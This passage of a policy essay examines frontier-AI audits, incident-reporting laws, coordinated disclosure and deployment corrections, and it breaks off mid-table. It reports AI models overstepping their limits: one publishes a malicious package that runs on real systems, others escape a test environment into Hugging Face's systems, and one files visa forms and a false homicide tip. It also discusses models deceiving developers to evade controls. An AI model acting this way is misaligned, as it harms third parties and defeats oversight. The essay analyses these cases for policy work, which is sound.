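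METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but for different reasons, and METR's main reason would no longer hold if a future model were much more capable. Anthropic would then have to rely on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found inadequate. An executive who read only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily approve the next model based on a finding that no longer applied.

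In November METR published two more documents, both on automated research and development, in which models speed up the creation of better models. This time METR had extensive access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

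The greater access made the work harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. A government agency cleared to see the redacted material could check that interpretation without revealing the material to competitors.

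Reviews can also change a developer's report. After METR criticized the section on automated research in the February edition, Anthropic planned changes to that section. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

### Three ways to organize the auditors

**Auditors hired by the company.** Companies can hire auditors without a new law, and the White House has set a 31 December deadline for them to do so. These audits can be quick, but the company sets the terms. For its check on Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, half the time the EU Code suggests for most such tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR took no payment and signed off on the final summary, but Anthropic had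 been able to edit the text.

Companies can voluntarily offer better terms, but they can also withdraw them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese news article that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis.

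Anthropic's draft bill would put this design into law with some additions. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its reporting. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

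**Auditors licensed by the government.** The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both rely on independent verification organizations, private auditors that assess a developer's safety measures. According to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, under the version before its November revision the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for the auditors' technical skill and independence, and could revoke the licence of one that did biased or shoddy work.

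A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, would give a licensed auditor of its choice access to its operations and records. Every six months, the auditor would report to the developer and the government at the same time on whether the developer's safety framework and practices were adequate. Smaller "large" developers would only need an auditor to certify that they followed their own framework, even if that framework was weak. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it earned any revenue, and so avoid the stricter audit.

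A developer could release two versions of a model in the six months between audit reports. METR, for example, published its summaries on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months apart. This gap matters less if the auditor is judging the company's general practices, but somebody still has to test each model. Under MONITOR, a developer would also need government approval before each release, so an auditor's delay or harsh finding could harm the developer much more.

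According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. These evaluators would not depend on the developer for their next contract, and they could see models the public doesn't know about. A government can also compare evidence from several companies without revealing one company's secrets to another.

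Staffing would be difficult. CAISI has an appropriation of $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on an earlier House draft. That draft would have raised the appropriation to $100 million and let the agency pay technical experts above normal civil-service rates. The UK has shown that a government body can do this work, since AISI produced the evidence on Mythos 5.2. But relying on one body can create a bottleneck. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the August incident with Mythos 5 and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If developers had needed AISI's approval for each release, they would have had to wait or release without those tests.

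| | Hired by the company | Licensed by government | Government staff inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the company grants | Operations and records, by law (FRONTIER) | Models before internal or external use (SAFE) |
| Independence | Weakest, because the company can end the arrangement | Stronger, but under FRONTIER the developer still chooses | No commercial dependence, but open to political pressure |
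| Expertise | Can be high; few specialist groups | Depends on licensing standards and on who enters the market | Depends on budget and pay |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Reports every six months under FRONTIER | Could be continuous once staffed; most of SAFE would start after 18 months |
| Who pays | The company, donors or the auditor itself | Normally the developer | Normally the taxpayer |

All three designs give more people access to sensitive information, which creates more targets for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

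### Will auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

The argument that they will has four premises:

1. A developer gains from a favourable finding.
2. An auditor that gives harsh findings is more likely to lose the developer's business.
3. Auditors have enough discretion to be lenient without lying.
4. Outsiders rarely find out that an audit was lenient.

If all four are true, auditors will tend to be lenient, even if none is corrupt, because lenient firms will keep more of their clients.

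A delayed release can cost a company a great deal of money, so the first premise is hard to deny. A developer also loses if its model causes a disaster, which gives it a reason to want the truth about its risks. Anthropic, for example, showed METR evidence that made Anthropic's own monitoring look worse. But a company that wants to know about its faults may still want to keep them from the public or a regulator.

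Most proposed remedies address the second premise. A rule that payment can't depend on results, like the one in Anthropic's draft, prevents a company from paying a bonus for a pass, but not from hiring a different auditor next year. Bot Mutiny reports that TechCrunch doubted the draft would keep payments from influencing evaluations. King expects competition to improve quality because no developer wants an auditor that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may also want a lenient auditor, and competition for its business will reward leniency too.

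Rotation is a better way to reduce an auditor's incentive to please the company it audits. An auditor that can serve a company for only, say, three years has less to gain from pleasing it in the final year. However, each new team would have to learn how the company's systems work, and the departing auditor might still hope for other work from the same company. The government could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers. Developers could then no longer reward leniency, but they also couldn't replace an incompetent auditor.

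METR's November work supports the third premise. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine it. An auditor that wanted to please its client could choose the most favorable interpretation and defend it honestly. Stricter rules would make this harder but would quickly become outdated.

Licensing targets the fourth premise, but it deters leniency only if the government has a decent chance of detecting it. Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future profit to an auditor, and a harsh report makes losing that client 40 percentage points more likely. Leniency toward that client is then worth $4 million. An auditor with four such clients would lose $40 million if it lost its licence, so leniency stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%. An auditor with only one such client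 would lose $10 million, so the chance would have to exceed 40%. These numbers are invented. However, few companies are likely to qualify as very large developers, so some auditors may well have only one or two such clients.

Evaluators can also have ties to developers that don't involve money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check on the company because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR's October review criticized Anthropic's methods while Anthropic held a veto, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this charge. It is weaker evidence about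 auditors that depend on fees. Government evaluators can also have conflicts of interest if they hope for a job at the company they inspect or answer to a minister who wants domestic companies to stay ahead.

The conclusion is therefore plausible but not inevitable. The fourth premise is probably the best one to target, because auditors have much less reason to be lenient if they expect someone to check their work. Under FRONTIER, the government gets each report at the same time as the developer, which helps because the developer can't have it softened first. Government evaluators could also repeat a random sample of audits and, after any incident, compare the auditor's last report with what happened. The evaluators would need enough skill to recognize a weak audit, so even a system built on private auditors needs a well-staffed public body.

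## Reporting incidents and dangerous capabilities

A model may break into a hospital's network the day after an auditor finishes a six-monthly report, so audits can't be the only source of warnings. Reporting rules cover the time between audits by specifying what a developer must report, to whom and by when. They limit T in the inequality F + T + A < L, where T is the time it takes to tell someone able to reduce the risk.

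### Four things to report

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds. Claude Mythos 5 did both when it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent tidy its files but requires an employee to approve each deletion. The agent proposes to delete a folder of patient records, and the employee notices just before clicking "approve". The agent stayed within its permissions and the hospital lost nothing, but a tired employee might have approved the deletion.

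In a security breach, someone gains unauthorized access to a model, its weights or the developer's systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a breach in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, but nobody took any weights. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

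A developer can discover a dangerous capability before any incident occurs. For example, its staff might find during testing that a model can break into the control systems of water utilities, before the model has harmed anyone or anyone outside the developer has used it.

An incident can also be evidence of a dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. A report written only about the incident would describe the damage to Hugging Face, but other companies would also want to know that a model could find and use such a flaw.

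Definitions of an incident also differ. In its monitor of AI events, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, calls an event an "incident" only if harm has occurred, and calls plausible future harm a "hazard". OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a hazard, because the government feared that users could bypass safeguards and use the models for hacking, but nobody had reported any harm. The definition matters in law because the duty to report usually depends on whether something counts as an "incident".

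### What the rules cover

Most of the rules deal with harm that has already happened much better than with capabilities that might cause it. California's law requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". One is harm from a catastrophic risk. Two others, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury, so the theft of a frontier model's weights would not trigger a report if nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

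The July text of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website has the same four kinds of incident but drops the injury conditions, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable. But the contractors' breach would probably still fall outside the definition, because they used the models without accessing the weights.

Neither list includes a dangerous capability that a developer finds in a test. The government may learn of it later, from the report due when the developer releases a model or from a summary of risks from internal use. California requires these summaries, usually every quarter, and the FRONTIER Act would too. If a developer sent its quarterly summary and found the next day that its model could attack water utilities, it could wait three months to report the finding.

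The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would close this gap. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents on to congressional leaders and committee chairs. Moran thinks a separate bill on reporting could attract support from both parties more easily than a broad one, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. Congress has moved slowly on AI bills in general, and none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor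 by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Catastrophic harm; access to weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
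| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, on a list close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents that the model caused or may have caused | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
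| House discussion draft (June 2026) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | CAISI; state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Catastrophic harm; any unauthorized access to weights; loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department; for imminent danger, law enforcement; state attorneys general who opt in |
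| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days after discovery | Secretary of Commerce |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act cut the normal deadline to three days, from the 15 that the same two sponsors had proposed in June. But most of these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the event or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that rarely searches its logs could therefore report an incident months after it happened without breaking the rule.

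### The visa applications

In May 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing submitted a US visa application through the State Department's public website, and in August it submitted 19 more, a department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked the department's systems. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the forms were incomplete, and the model filed them after practice environments had failed to load.

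Anthropic discovered the applications in late September, about four months after the first one. It told the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days later.

Anthropic's search also found a false murder tip. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was under instructions to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

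Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the police learned of it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to a spam folder, so it did not mislead any detectives, but a tip that named a real person could have done far more damage in 81 days.

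On 9 October Anthropic published a report on these and other unintended actions, but gave no details about the government agencies involved other than the Philadelphia police. The company also said it had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

The White House responded the same day through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created on 4 October. In a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full, the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the damage, cooperate with law enforcement and prevent repeats, and called this process "not optional". It also told Anthropic to inform the affected organizations and the public. But the task force did not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or specify where to send future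 reports. Curi and colleagues also noted that the statement did not make clear what penalties or enforcement a company would face for failing to report an incident.

The statement's legal force is also doubtful. It referred to the government's memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but the White House accord creates no legal duties. The government can pressure companies in other ways, as its June restrictions on Mythos and Fable showed, so a company might report for fear of what the government could do, even if no statute requires it to. But the company would have to guess which events the government wants reported.

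Suppose Anthropic found the visa applications on 28 September, the same day as the police tip. The rules would then have applied as follows:

- California's law would not have required a report. The applications injured no one, caused no catastrophic harm and did not deceive Anthropic. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and New York's list would probably have given the same answer.
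- The EU Code would probably not have required one either. A serious cybersecurity breach is the closest category, but the model used a form that was open to anyone.
- The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 1 October if the applications counted as "loss of control", which the bill does not define. They would count if the phrase covered any action outside a test's intended limits, but not if it meant that Anthropic could no longer stop the model. The model would also have to exceed the bill's computation threshold.
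- The June House draft would have given Anthropic until 13 October, if the applications had counted as a critical safety incident.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would have set a deadline of 5 October, if the Commerce Department's thresholds had covered the event.

None of these rules clearly required a report. The White House statement did cover the applications, but it came after the event and its only deadline was "immediately".

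Legislators could reasonably leave such events out, because twenty incomplete forms are a minor nuisance and an agency responsible for preventing catastrophes should not spend its time on them. One reason to include them is that they were an early sign of a more serious problem. A model was taking real actions in what its developer had intended as an exercise, as the Claude models also did when they broke into companies' systems. If Anthropic had found the May application promptly and told other developers, some of them might have checked their test environments before July.

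A separate category for minor events would serve both purposes. A developer could send a short monthly list of near misses and small incidents, with a line on the cause of each, and keep urgent reports for serious incidents. Under the EU Code, a developer should report related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident that has already occurred.

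The rules in the table also do little to ensure that the people affected are told. Developers normally report to an emergency office under California's rules, and would normally report to the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act. Neither duty would have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. The White House statement goes further than the FRONTIER Act here, and legislators could easily add a similar duty to notify anyone a model has misled or whose systems it has entered.

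### Coordinated disclosure of capabilities

In June 2024 AI policy researchers proposed coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a process for reporting dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. It borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The proposal has three roles: finders, a coordinator and defenders.

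A finder is anyone with evidence of a dangerous capability, such as the developer, a contracted tester, a government evaluator or an independent researcher. For example, a tester who discovers that an unreleased model can break into the controllers that run water pumps would report it to the coordinator, a clearing house that the proposal would place inside the US government. Some finders, such as developers, could be legally required to report, while others could report voluntarily.

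The coordinator checks whether the report is credible, compares it with others and decides how urgent it is. It might notice, for example, that two companies have reported similar abilities in the same month, which neither company could know alone. It passes the important reports to defenders who can reduce the risk. For the pumps, the defenders would include the agency responsible for water security, the manufacturer of the controllers and the developer of the model. The proposal calls for appointing a lead agency for each type of risk in advance, so that the coordinator already knows whom to call in an emergency.

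The defenders then assess the danger and start repairs before the public, including potential attackers, hears about the capability. Suppose repairs take six months and rival developers are eight months behind. A report in the first week leaves time to finish, but if the developer waits up to three months for its next quarterly summary, the repairs may finish a month too late.

To be useful to defenders, a report should identify the model and version, what it can do, how often it succeeds, and how much help the testers gave it. It should also state who can use the model now, which safeguards would stop someone from misusing it, when the developer plans to release it, and who else knows about the capability. In the water example, the manufacturer would need to know which controllers are vulnerable and whether the model needed a password to get in. The coordinator could send those details to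 the manufacturer alone and give other recipients only a warning.

The FRONTIER Act requires much less information about an incident. A report must contain the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the Commerce Department requires by regulation. The bill's reporting section does not require the department to pass warnings to water utilities or other defenders.

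The comparison with software flaws has limits. A software company can usually patch a flaw in its own product, but no single company can fix thousands of water systems. Repairs therefore take longer, which is a reason to report earlier. Some capabilities have no good repair. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, defenders can prepare vaccines or monitor DNA orders, but they can't remove the human body's underlying vulnerability. The best response may be to keep the model away from people who would misuse it.

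A more serious objection is that the government may misuse the reports. An official who learns that a model can break into foreign computer systems may want to use it, and an official who dislikes the developer may use the report against it. A list of dangerous capabilities would also attract spies. Legislators could reduce these risks by placing the coordinator in a civilian agency, restricting the use of reports for other purposes, and limiting who can read them. The FRONTIER Act already limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Some risk of misuse would remain, but it seems worth accepting for capabilities that the developer cannot defend against alone. Otherwise, the operators of vulnerable equipment, such as pumps, would learn of the danger from an attack.

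### Employees, researchers and rival companies

Developers have reasons to keep quiet about their own problems, so a reporting system needs other sources. Employees and contractors are often the first to see warning signs. In a letter to Anthropic about the cybersecurity tests, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected outbound network traffic, and whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not answered the first question. There is no evidence that anyone noticed anything, but a technician who saw such traffic would have needed a safe way to report it.

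California's law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not cover an accountant who came across a hidden test result, or an outside contractor who built the test.

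The June House draft would have covered a wider group, banning retaliation against both employees and independent contractors, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan. An employee who suffered retaliation would have been entitled to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. However, the draft protected reports of violations of federal AI law. An engineer who warned the government that a model could attack water utilities might not be reporting a violation if the developer had followed every rule. Protection from dismissal should therefore extend to anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a serious danger, as California's does for the employees it covers.

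The FRONTIER Act dropped the House draft's protection for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report incidents through its confidential channel, and an employee could presumably use it too. But confidentiality does not stop a company from firing someone it suspects of making a report. The Commerce Department would also have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public.

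Companies can permit their staff to speak in particular cases. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the cybersecurity incidents, for example, allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Such permission is useful once an investigation has begun, but an employee who wants to report a problem before then needs protection that does not depend on the company's consent.

Independent researchers have to try to break a model's safeguards to find out whether they hold, which may violate the developer's terms of use. The developer could close their accounts or sue them. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to do either if the researcher follows certain rules, such as testing in good faith, leaving other people's data alone and reporting the flaw privately before publishing. The EU Code gives independent evaluators this kind of protection. A criminal who is caught can try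 to exploit a safe harbour by pretending to be a researcher. Requiring prompt reports makes this harder, because someone who has found a flaw and told nobody for a month can't easily claim to have been helping.

Researchers also need someone to receive their findings. The 2024 proposal recommends that developers set up clear intake procedures, modelled on those for reporting software flaws. A good procedure gives a contact address, a deadline for the first reply and another body to approach if the company doesn't answer. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models, so a central coordinator would also help by letting the researcher send one report instead of contacting each company separately.

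Outsiders have already given important warnings, including the tip about the contractors and the UK AI Security Institute's report on Mythos 5, which Anthropic dates to 4 August.

Rival companies can also warn each other. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to do the same. The disclosures were public, so every developer could check its own tests without waiting for a coordinator. Public disclosure suited this case because the main lesson was about checking test environments, but it would be much less suitable for a newly found way to attack water pumps.

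A company's report about a competitor is harder to judge. In June, a report from Amazon raised concerns in the US government about one of Anthropic's models. A source familiar with the administration's view told Axios that Anthropic had initially insisted there was no real issue and refused to act (*They screwed us*, 2026). That is one side's account of a bitter dispute. A company may exaggerate a rival's problems, but it may also have the skill and access to find problems that the rival has missed or played down. Whoever receives such a report should therefore repeat the test instead of relying on either company.

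Developers may also worry that sharing information with rivals will look like collusion. A 2015 law lets companies exchange cybersecurity information without antitrust concerns, and the June House draft would have extended it to 2035. That law suits warnings about software flaws, but it might not cover a finding about biological weapons.

### Too many reports and too few

A duty to report can produce too many reports or too few. If the definition of what must be reported is vague and the penalties are high, cautious companies will report everything, and the recipient may miss the serious cases. If companies fear what will happen after they report, they will interpret the definition narrowly and stay silent. Both can happen at once, with one company sending hundreds of trivial reports while another keeps quiet about a stolen model.

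When an agency can't examine every report, a broad definition of a reportable incident works only if the agency can sort the reports by severity. Suppose ten serious events happen in a month and the staff can examine 20 reports. Under a narrow definition, the agency receives five reports, three of them serious, and the staff examine them all. Under a broad definition, it receives 200 reports, including all ten serious ones. If the staff choose 20 at random, they can expect to find only one serious event, compared with three under the narrow definition. But if companies had to rate the severity of each event, and eight of the serious ones were among the 20 rated most urgent, the staff would find eight.

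The CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of online child sexual abuse, has had trouble managing the large volume of reports that companies send it. AI reports could be even harder to sort, because officials have less experience with questions such as whether a model's high score on a test means that it could attack a real network. Many of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal said that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Worked examples would help, particularly of borderline cases such as the visa applications.

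But fear of liability discourages companies from reporting. A report creates a dated record of what the company knew, which a regulator or an injured person's lawyer can later use. A report may also provoke the government. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, Ben Murphy, a scholar at the Institute for Progress think tank, warned that developers might be less willing to talk to the government about potential vulnerabilities and might keep more models to themselves. Fortune (2026), which reported his comments, noted that Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired.

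Later events only partly support Murphy's prediction. Anthropic disclosed several incidents between July and October, after the restrictions, so the government's action did not stop it from reporting. But Anthropic has promoted itself as taking safety seriously, and it may gain more from openness than other companies do. There is also no way to count the incidents that companies have decided not to report.

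The most common way to address this fear is to keep reports confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the FRONTIER Act would limit access to them within the Commerce Department. Confidentiality also keeps details away from attackers. But it prevents the public from telling whether the recipient acted on a report, and people who have been harmed may never find out. A sensible compromise is to keep the technical details secret, tell affected people promptly, and publish a general account once defenders have repaired the problem.

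Legislators could also bar prosecutors from using an honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, but still let them prove the same facts with other evidence. A company would then lose little by reporting. The protection would have to exclude companies that had acted recklessly or hidden earlier incidents, because otherwise they could use reporting to escape punishment.

Graded deadlines help with both problems. The EU Code allows two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure but 15 for many other harms, which gives companies more time to check the less urgent cases. The first report can be short. Under the Code, the developer updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers amend their reports, so a 72-hour deadline would not force them to choose between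 reporting a guess and reporting late.

Dangerous capabilities need a different scale from incidents, because they can't be ranked by harm that hasn't occurred. The reporting deadline could depend on how soon someone might misuse the capability. A developer might have 24 hours to report if the model is already public, a week if only its own staff can use it, and a month if the capability is weak and using it still requires expert help. Whoever receives the reports would then see the most urgent cases first, and the developer would have time to repeat a test if the result was in doubt.

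Published figures would help show whether companies report too much or too little, but California's law does not require any until 2027. From then on, the state's emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal report from January 2028. A low count would be hard to interpret because it could mean that few critical safety incidents occurred, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies did not look for them.

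## Responding to a report, from first assessment to withdrawal

Anthropic was able to contain the contractors' breach within 90 minutes of the outside tip because it controlled access. If the tip had gone to California's emergency office instead, officials could only have passed it on. A report reduces a risk only if it reaches someone with the means and authority to change something, and who that is depends on the danger. The time that person needs to act is A in the inequality F + T + A < L, and it is often the longest of the three terms on the left.

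### The stages of a response

Suppose a developer released a model a month ago, and hospitals, banks and software firms have since built it into their products. A researcher reports that connecting the model to a new tool for analysing industrial equipment enables it to shut down a water utility's pumps.

The developer first assesses how serious the reported problem is. Its engineers repeat the test on isolated equipment, and the model succeeds in three of 20 attempts. This shows that the problem is real, but not how often a real attack would succeed. The engineers also search the logs for accounts that have tried something similar.

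Containment keeps the damage from growing while the facts are uncertain. The developer might block the tool for everyone, suspend two suspicious accounts and preserve the logs. It can do this before finishing the assessment, because it can unblock the tool the next day if the report turns out to be wrong.

The developer then notifies those affected. The utilities and the maker of the controllers need technical details, while customers who have lost a function need to know how long it will be unavailable. In the illustrative scenarios in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the developer gives priority to customers in safety-critical work, so that they can switch to other systems or to human staff.

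Correction deals with the cause. The developer might train the model to refuse such requests, while the manufacturer repairs the controllers. Before restoring the tool, the developer should let outside testers try to defeat the correction. It can also reopen access to a small group before everyone else. Afterwards, it works out why its own tests missed the ability, adds the scenario to its threat models and warns other developers.

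O'Brien and colleagues adapted their procedure from incident response in cybersecurity. They want developers to prepare much of it in advance by deciding which events trigger which response, who may order it and what customers will use instead. They suggest giving the job of responding to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock. In the pump case, a centre with written authority could block the tool on a Saturday night. Without that authority, an engineer would have to find an executive willing to anger customers on the evidence of three successful tests.

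### Corrections to a released model

A deployment correction is a change that a developer makes to a released model, or to people's access to it, in order to reduce a danger. O'Brien and colleagues group these corrections into five classes:

- **Users:** the developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- **Frequency:** it caps the number of prompts, users or applications, or the number of calls the model can make to other software.
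- **Capabilities and features:** it filters out dangerous outputs such as malware, stops customers from training the model further, or limits how far the model can act on its own.
- **Uses:** it forbids high-stakes applications, offers a version that does only one job, or cuts off tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** it takes the model off the market, powers off the machines or destroys the model. It may also rule out a new release until independent reviewers approve one.

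The right response depends on how the harm happens. In one scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes AI agents practical for many more people. Some people then use agents to destabilize a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later. This works because the attackers needed a large volume of outputs. A limit on prompts would do little against someone who needed a single answer, such as the design of a pathogen, so a filter would suit that case better.

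In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a second company's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping access open for trusted customers, but the attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

An example with invented numbers shows when a partial correction is enough. Suppose the pump problem creates a 0.5% chance each day of an attack that would cause $1 billion in harm, an expected loss of $5 million a day. Withdrawing the model would prevent all of that loss but cost customers $20 million a day. Blocking the tool is clearly better, because it would prevent 80% of the loss, or $4 million a day, and cost only $1 million a day.

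Now suppose the daily chance rises to 3%, and attackers find ways around the block, so that it prevents only 20% of the expected loss. The expected loss is then $30 million a day. The block saves $6 million a day and costs $1 million, while withdrawal saves $30 million and costs $20 million. Withdrawal therefore has the larger net benefit, $10 million a day against $5 million.

### What makes withdrawal costly or impossible

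Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Withdrawing an established model could break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors, and in some industries people could die. A company that withdraws a model as a precaution may also fall behind a less careful rival. Developers can reduce these risks by providing for corrections in their contracts and by helping customers prepare a fallback, such as an older model.

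In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a Commerce Department letter of 12 June required a licence for any export or transfer of Mythos and Fable, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The order concerned foreign users, but Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late that night. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. A list of verified users, prepared beforehand, might have let American hospitals keep using the models over the weekend. By 30 June the department had authorized release to specific trusted partners, in effect creating such a list after the withdrawal.

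The order also came in the same week that Anthropic widely released Fable, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Few customers can have come to rely on the model by then, so the order did far less damage than it would have done a year later.

None of these corrections works on weights that people have already downloaded, so O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose developers still control access. The people defending the likely targets have to do most of the responding when a model is open-weight or stolen.

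### Legal powers to stop a model

A developer may disagree that its model is dangerous and refuse to restrict it. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to add safeguards to a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

In the United States, comparable powers exist only in bills and drafts. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office described the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Anthropic's draft would set a numerical threshold. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026) reports that the company has confirmed circulating the draft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers but gives the decision to an official instead of a judge.

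| Instrument | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
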